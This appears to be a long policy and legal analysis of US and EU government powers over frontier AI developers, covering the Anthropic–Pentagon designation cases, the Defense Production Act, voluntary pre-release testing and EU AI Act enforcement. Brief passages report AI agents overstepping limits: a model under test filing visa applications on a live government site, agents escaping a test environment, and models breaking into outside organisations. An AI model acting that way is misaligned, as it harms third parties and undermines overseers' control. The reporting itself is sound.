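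Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the newer statute. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it covers only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. On the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes this warning; it was published by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

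The majority has a good textual argument, because Congress used "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and judges usually assume that such a change means something. But "any person" can include Americans without covering everything an American supplier openly does with its own product. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading every one of them could be a supply-chain risk, and the statute would do little to help the Pentagon distinguish dangerous suppliers from stubborn ones. Lawyers writing in National Law Review add that the same logic could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

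### Retaliation and due process

Anthropic also argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions. To win, it had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

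Judge Lin found that Anthropic had met this test. Hegseth's post had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum had attributed the higher risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record showed nobody raising a possible designation until the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered harm, but found no causal connection between the two. It reasoned that the company had argued for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that relations broke down when it refused a contract term.

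The majority's argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for a long time without any penalty. By February 2026, the Pentagon had demanded their removal and Amodei had publicly criticised that demand. The courts were also reviewing different actions. Judge Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that extended to private business unrelated to defence. A contract dispute does not explain measures that broad, and the government announced them in openly political language. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, which the Pentagon might plausibly have imposed on a supplier that refused the same terms without public criticism. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation is persuasive for the measures announced on social media, but less certain for the exclusion alone.

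On due process, Judge Lin said Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. When the government damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for public contracts, it normally has to give notice and hear objections first. She saw no emergency that justified skipping this step, and an earlier hearing would have let Anthropic correct Michael's mistake about the technology.

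The D.C. Circuit majority thought a hearing afterwards was enough. It cited the need for speed in national security matters and noted that the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute. But the Pentagon had given itself up to six months to stop using Claude, and it used Anthropic's models in that war after the talks collapsed. The majority also considered the missing steps harmless because Anthropic eventually responded and Hegseth did not change his mind. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" in February, so his refusal to reverse it in June is weak evidence that he would have ignored the same facts earlier.

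### Where the cases stand

Judge Lin had suspended all three measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party until the court decides the case. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Judge Lin's August ruling made the injunction permanent but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Later coverage in National Law Review reports no further action in the California case after that ruling.

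The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation, the part of the exclusion before that court. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation has therefore stayed in force, and Anthropic's victory in California does not remove it.

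On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same panel or the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. The Trump administration opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision on the petition has become public. Full courts rarely grant such requests, but lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

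### What exclusion does to the company and its rules

The surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. It applies to contractors mainly through a standard clause in federal contracts, which forbids the use of excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". A company that uses Claude to build software for the Air Force must stop using it for that work, but can keep using it for unrelated commercial customers. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying Anthropic's products.

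It is less clear whether the clause covers systems that support a defence contract only indirectly, such as accounting or personnel software that runs on Claude. The Pentagon and its main contractors have been asking suppliers to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect some companies to remove Claude entirely rather than work out which uses are covered, so the clause may in practice affect more uses than it legally covers.

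Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company about the measures, and one partner had already switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. The D.C. Circuit, however, noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and the company listed on the stock market in November. Investors clearly do not expect the exclusion to ruin the company. But Judge Lin's injunction stopped the broadest measures in March, so the company's growth since then is weak evidence of what the original ban would have done.

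Exclusion gives Hegseth no power to edit Anthropic's usage policy or its safety programme. The two restrictions are contract terms, and the Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate document. Anthropic loosened that policy on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, but the reasons it gave did not concern military use. It made its concessions on military use during the negotiations, before the designation.

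Michael's remarks on CNBC on 20 November also suggest that the restrictions remain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic is still a risk because its terms of service prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. That description is broader than the two restrictions in the court record, and he may have been exaggerating or referring to other terms, but he was complaining that the company still refused some uses. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for war or supply-chain activities.

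Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic while the Pentagon excluded it. By April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun deploying the company's Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration with Amodei. Officials evidently wanted Anthropic's cybersecurity abilities enough to work around the dispute, which weakened both the penalty and the claim that the company could not be trusted.

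The exclusion may have more influence on other developers. Hegseth said in the February meeting that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the former officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in before 27 February, and the public might never have heard about it.

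### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat would have gone further, because it aimed to compel supply. The first title of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute from 1950, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders he finds them capable of fulfilling, and to put those orders ahead of other work. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company that receives one of these "rated orders" generally has to accept it and reschedule other customers if necessary. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

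In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the most capable AI models report on their training and safety tests. This was much less intrusive than telling companies what to build or on what terms to sell it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A simple priority order, which moves the government to the front of the queue, would not have helped Hegseth because Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon. He would have needed to order Claude Gov without the two contractual restrictions, which would have been technically easy. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce those restrictions or see how the Pentagon used the model, so the company might only have had to deliver the same model under a contract that omitted them.

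The law is less certain. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that the two restrictions are such terms, since they had been in every version of its Pentagon policy. The government could reply that the phrase covers only ordinary commercial matters such as price and delivery, and that a supplier should not be able to escape a defence order by writing its objections into its standard contract. The government's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but the wording leaves Anthropic a serious argument.

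An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. Removing a contract clause does not change how Claude behaves, and it may still refuse some requests because Anthropic trained it to. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic could say that it has never sold a model without those safeguards. The government might answer that the company already makes special versions for national security customers and can make another. It could also cite March 2020, when Trump used the Act to require General Motors to make ventilators, which it had not sold before. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, so that case only weakly supports forcing an unwilling company to design something new.

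Some lawyers would use the Act aggressively for other purposes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) called on Trump to use it to order copyright holders to license their works to AI companies for training, on reasonable terms. Such an order would only require owners to share something that already exists, whereas retraining a model would depend on engineers willing to make a product their employer considers unsafe.

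Anthropic would probably also raise constitutional objections. It could argue that choosing what a model will and will not say is expression, and that forced retraining would compel it to speak. Courts have not settled whether training choices count as speech. They have become sceptical when officials claim sweeping new powers under old statutes, although they tend to defer more to the president in wartime. A judge could plausibly approve an order to supply the existing model on new terms but reject an order to retrain it.

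None of this reached a court because Hegseth carried out the threat of a designation instead. Judge Lin still treated Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that the government's fear of Anthropic was not genuine. The two threats do not strictly contradict each other, since a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. But if Hegseth really believed that Anthropic might sabotage military systems, it is hard to see why he would have considered forcing the company to keep supplying them.

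## Voluntary testing and government requests without a legal order

A government can also change a release just by asking. In late June 2026, while Anthropic's two newest models were offline under the Commerce Department's export-control order, the White House asked OpenAI to keep its next model, GPT-5.6, from most customers. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it did, and the public waited 13 days for a model that a small group of approved partners was already using.

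### What the June executive order asks for

President Trump had set up a voluntary testing scheme on 2 June, ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". Only hacking abilities count, so a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark and after consulting other officials.

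Under the scheme, a developer can

- ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies;
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Officials would therefore see a model even before a limited preview. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware.

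The order sets no penalty for a company that declines to submit a model for testing or whose model gets a worrying result, and it gives officials no new power to delay a release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Commerce claimed to be using one of those powers when it wrote to Anthropic, so its letter did not contradict the order, even though the effect was close to mandatory licensing.

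The order does not specify who will examine the models. It assigns the design of the scheme to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must consult the Commerce Department through its standards institute, NIST. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests frontier models, does not appear in the text. CAISI already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyberattack, biological-weapon and chemical-weapon risks, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new scheme might build on that work.

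CAISI is a small body to build on. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could bring the centre more money and attention, but it would make it harder for outsiders to trust that its findings are purely technical.

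The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework the order called for. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what participating companies agree to.

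### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source, described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

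OpenAI launched the limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and was limiting the preview at their request. About 20 partners got access to Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, according to The Next Web (2026). The vetting of partners was informal. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it shared their names with the government, which gave feedback.

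This went further than the June order. The order lets officials help choose early partners if the developer wants their help, but it gives them no say in when the company may release the model to everyone else.

OpenAI objected mildly, saying that a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release models and that companies and the government were working without the concrete standards Trump's order had called for, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That article reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions, and OpenAI began the public release the next day. Quartz (2026) wrote that the administration had "approved" the release. A White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that companies do not need one.

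The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had asked its customers to wait while the government evaluated the model, as a company does when it needs approval. The denial also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If no official made a decision, a business left off the list has nothing to appeal.

OpenAI could have refused, so the request was not strictly an override, but for most customers it had the same effect as a temporary ban. The request may not have cost OpenAI much. Fortune reported that the company planned two more weeks of human testing before launch, about as long as the preview lasted. Anthropic lost all sales of Fable 5 for 19 days. Any executive comparing the two cases would see that agreeing early costs a company less money.

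### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration later turned to how companies control their models internally. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

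Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

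The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company can choose an auditor and a test that suit it. It also leaves release decisions to each company's executives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that turning the four steps into law might later make sense.

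Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play and will also consider how agencies could respond better to AI incidents under their existing powers. The force is advisory, and nothing in its announced mandate lets it stop a release.

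The force's leaders have sometimes talked as if they could give orders. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. The force responded that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the government had not said how it would check compliance or punish a company that stayed silent.

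At its meeting on 15 October, the force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force also set up a working group on the accord and put Michael in charge of a system for companies to report incidents. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents during training. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary.

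Clayton then said that the government should be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael told the task force on 12 November about progress on national reporting standards. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) said that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of that month. Michael's role may not encourage candour, given his part in the dispute with Anthropic.

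### Why companies agree

Less than two weeks earlier, Commerce had taken a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI had a recent example of what could happen if it refused. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form", and that description also fits the request to OpenAI.

Large AI companies also want government contracts, which Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) gives as a reason they defer to Trump. Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work had shown how expensive a dispute with one department can become.

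Pending legislation gives companies another reason to cooperate. In June a bipartisan draft in Congress proposed a federal AI framework that would temporarily displace certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A company that prefers one federal rule to many state ones needs political support in Washington. Taking part in voluntary tests also helps it argue against bills that would replace requests with binding powers.

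Reputation matters more as more companies join voluntary testing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that participation may become an industry norm. If it does, a developer that skipped the tests would have a hard time justifying that decision after an accident.

Some companies probably comply because they agree with the policy. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies may also cooperate because the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no company does. So a company's compliance is not, by itself, evidence of coercion.

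### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

US officials may try to persuade a company, but the First Amendment forbids them to threaten it in order to suppress speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it after a school shooting in 2018. The NRA said she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups.

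The court held that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. A plaintiff has to show conduct that someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action, made to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

OpenAI could have pointed to the government's power over it and to what had just happened to Anthropic. But no explicit threat against OpenAI has become public, and the White House cited security rather than anything the company had said. OpenAI would also have had to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, which is unsettled. *Vullo* would help a company much more if officials wanted different political answers from its model, or delayed a launch because its chief executive had criticised the president.

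A company that consents rarely challenges any of this in court. It has the same reasons not to sue as Anthropic had in June, and having agreed makes it harder to prove coercion. In *Vullo*, the insurance companies settled with the regulator, and the NRA, which had lost their services, brought the case. A business left off OpenAI's list would be in a position similar to the NRA's, but it would have to prove that the government, rather than OpenAI, had kept it off. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that kind of link.

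A plaintiff who wins on the principle may still get no compensation. In 2025 an appeals court ended the NRA's claim against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable. Government pressure can also be hard to prove. Hegseth's public posts helped Anthropic prove retaliation in California, but a polite phone call leaves much less evidence.

### Speed against accountability

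The best argument for requests is that they are fast and can be tailored to the problem. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 began and ended within two weeks, and no agency could have written a rule in that time. Commerce's letter to Anthropic took effect even faster but ended up cutting off everyone, whereas the White House could ask OpenAI to start with organisations it trusted.

Officials may also learn more through voluntary testing. The company has the model, the test results and the engineers who understand them, and its staff are more likely to mention an early worry to a tester who cannot fine them for it. This advantage shrinks if companies come to think that voluntary testing could lead to an export-control order.

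Critics said the June order was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to act, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", according to California Insider. They are right that a voluntary approach works worst on the developer that most needs restraining, because a reckless company with no government business can refuse.

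Other critics worry about how officials will use their influence. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reported. This concern gained some support in June, when Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request within the same fortnight. The difference may be justified, because Fable 5 was already on sale with a known bypass. But the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether the government held both companies to the same standard.

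Choosing which customers get early access also gives those customers a commercial advantage. About 20 organisations could use OpenAI's best model nearly two weeks before their competitors. This is easy to defend for a power company repairing its own systems, but harder for a software firm that gets its product out first. The government published no criteria for telling such cases apart.

A private request is a reasonable way to gain a few days while officials examine a specific danger. Routine private requests are harder to justify, because the government then has time to publish its criteria, name the official responsible and set an end date, none of which requires licensing power.

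## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union has put into law much of what the White House has so far arranged by request. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand information from AI developers, test their models and order a model off the EU market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them, the request for information, although it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

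### Which models the Commission supervises

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules for finished AI products, such as software that screens job applicants. Only the Commission, the EU's executive arm, can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), and it does so through its AI Office. Under Article 88, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its enforcement powers when they need help with their own cases.

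Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Extra duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that this category includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the risks.

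A company has to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, but it can then release the model without waiting for a licence or approval.

### From an alert to an evaluation

A case can start with a warning from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of the members must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission does not have to act on an alert. If it decides to investigate, it must first inform the European AI Board, on which each member state has one representative.

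The Commission can also investigate without an alert. Businesses that build products on another company's model may file complaints through a European Commission channel (2026), and the AI Office has set up a separate tool for whistleblowers.

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a company for the documents the Act requires it to keep, or for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer even if its model is safe.

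According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a company's lawyers because companies do not have to answer a "simple" request for certain AI systems the office also supervises, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 91 has no such optional request for general-purpose models.

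If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the Board. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts for these evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline in each request for access.

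*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation that the Commission adopted on 20 July, lets officials ask for the model weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Officials can also require the company to switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the testers are doing. The June executive order gives American officials no comparable right.

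Developers have some protection. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols. These security rules matter because a careless evaluator with access to the weights could cause the kind of leak the Act is supposed to prevent. When the Commission checks an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

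### What an Article 93 "request" requires

Article 93 contains the power to override a release. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a company to

- comply with its general duties, such as documentation and copyright (Articles 53 and 54);
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

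Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a company under Article 101 for intentionally or negligently failing to carry out the requested measure. The White House's request to OpenAI in June carried no such penalty. A company that receives a valid Article 93 request can argue with the Commission or go to court, but its chief executive has no right to ignore it.

The Commission must evaluate a model and have a serious concern about it before asking for a safety measure such as a better filter. Oddly, a recall, which is far more drastic, only has to meet the general test of what is necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the rules would let the Commission withdraw a model it had never tested, but not ask the developer to make the same model safer.

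EU judges would probably not let the Commission exploit this. They require public measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to show why nothing milder would work, and it would struggle to do that without having tested the model. Still, the wording gives it some room to act without testing in an emergency, or when a company refuses to let the testers in.

Most disputes will probably end earlier, in the Act's "structured dialogue". The AI Office may open one before it requests information, access or a measure. During a dialogue about a measure, the developer of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

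Suppose a model gives too much help with hacking, and its developer offers to limit that ability to vetted security teams in Europe. If the Commission makes the offer binding, it gets the restriction without proving a breach of the AI Act, and the company keeps its product on sale. The chief executive would then find it harder to drop the restriction than to drop a line from the company's safety programme, because the Commission could reopen the case. This resembles the deal Anthropic made with the Commerce Department in June, except that the AI Act expressly provides for this kind of arrangement.

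If a company refuses an Article 93 request, the Commission's remedy is a fine, and the Act gives it no power to switch off the company's servers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which in other EU laws accumulates daily until a company obeys, but only in a sentence about how to calculate the amount. The article never expressly gives the Commission the power to impose one. A rich company could therefore keep a profitable model on sale for a while and treat the fine as a cost. This would be a considerable risk, because continued defiance could lead to further proceedings and many European customers would not want to build on a model that the Commission had told its developer to withdraw.

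### Emergency measures

Under the July regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can prevent a company from putting a model on the market at all. To order them, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

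This is the closest thing in EU law to the letter that took Fable 5 offline, but its legal basis could be challenged. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and the EU treaties do not let it use that kind of authority to create important new powers. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, itself contains a power to order interim measures, but the AI Act has no equivalent article for general-purpose models.

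The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation merely provides an urgent procedure for doing so. That argument is reasonable, although Article 93 provides for requests, while the regulation provides for orders. Enforcement is also a problem, because Article 101 does not list breach of an interim measure among the grounds for a fine. The Commission's legal position would be stronger if it combined the interim measure with an Article 93 request.

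### Fines and the right to be heard

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under a 2019 EU product-safety regulation. RGPD's *Article 94* summarises these as the rights to know about a procedure, present arguments and challenge the decision. Under the 2019 regulation, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Anthropic had no such opportunity to respond before the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

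The procedure for fines is longer. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A small group of its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the rest of the evidence file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, but the total is normally limited to ten years.

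The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5 per cent of its turnover.

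These are ceilings, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the company had made. It has imposed large fines on American technology companies under other laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### Review by the EU courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act (Recital 169). Its power is greatest over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. It can annul a recall decision but cannot replace it with a different remedy.

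To challenge an Article 93 request in court, a company might have to show that the request is a decision. EU courts review acts that have binding legal effects, and a request that can lead to a fine should qualify. Otherwise, a company would have to disobey the request and risk the fine before it could get a ruling.

Suing does not suspend the Commission's decision. The company has to ask the court's president for a suspension, and show that it has a plausible case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm in the meantime. Financial loss alone rarely meets that standard. A final judgment often takes years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete, so the application for a suspension could matter more to the chief executive.

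### How safety programmes come under supervision

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the detail on managing systemic risk that the Act leaves out. It is a voluntary document from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they meet their legal duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Tech Policy Press, while Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign.

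A signatory with a systemic-risk model has to write a safety and security framework setting out the levels of risk it will accept, how it will test for them and who inside the company is responsible. The company sends the framework, and any update, to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. By the time the model goes on the EU market, the company should also have given the office a model report explaining the test results, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. In some circumstances it can deliver the full report slightly later. It must also report serious incidents.

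Companies usually publish redacted versions of such documents, but the AI Office gets nearly everything. It can compare the company's promises with its test results and use an information request to ask about any gaps. The company still sets its own thresholds. Under the Code, it commits to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but the Code doesn't give a number for acceptable risk.

The AI Office cannot veto a framework before launch, but it can reject some of a company's claims:

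- If a developer argues that its model meets the technical threshold but exceptionally poses no systemic risk, the Commission can reject the argument and apply the extra duties.
- If a developer has not signed the Code, it has to show that it complies by some other adequate means, and the Commission can find those means inadequate.
- If a signatory's framework or report is too weak, the Commission can find that the company has breached Article 55, because signing the Code gives no immunity.

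The document that the AI Office supervises may not be the one that the company's executives care about most. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal filings, so either chief executive could loosen the voluntary policy without changing the filing. If the AI Office then discovered that the company's practice fell short of the filing, it would have a case.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that before August the AI Office could only engage informally with developers. It argues that the office's choices in the first months of enforcement will affect whether companies take the Code seriously. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says the office may use formal powers if these dialogues are not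 sufficient.

### The first four months

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers began, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

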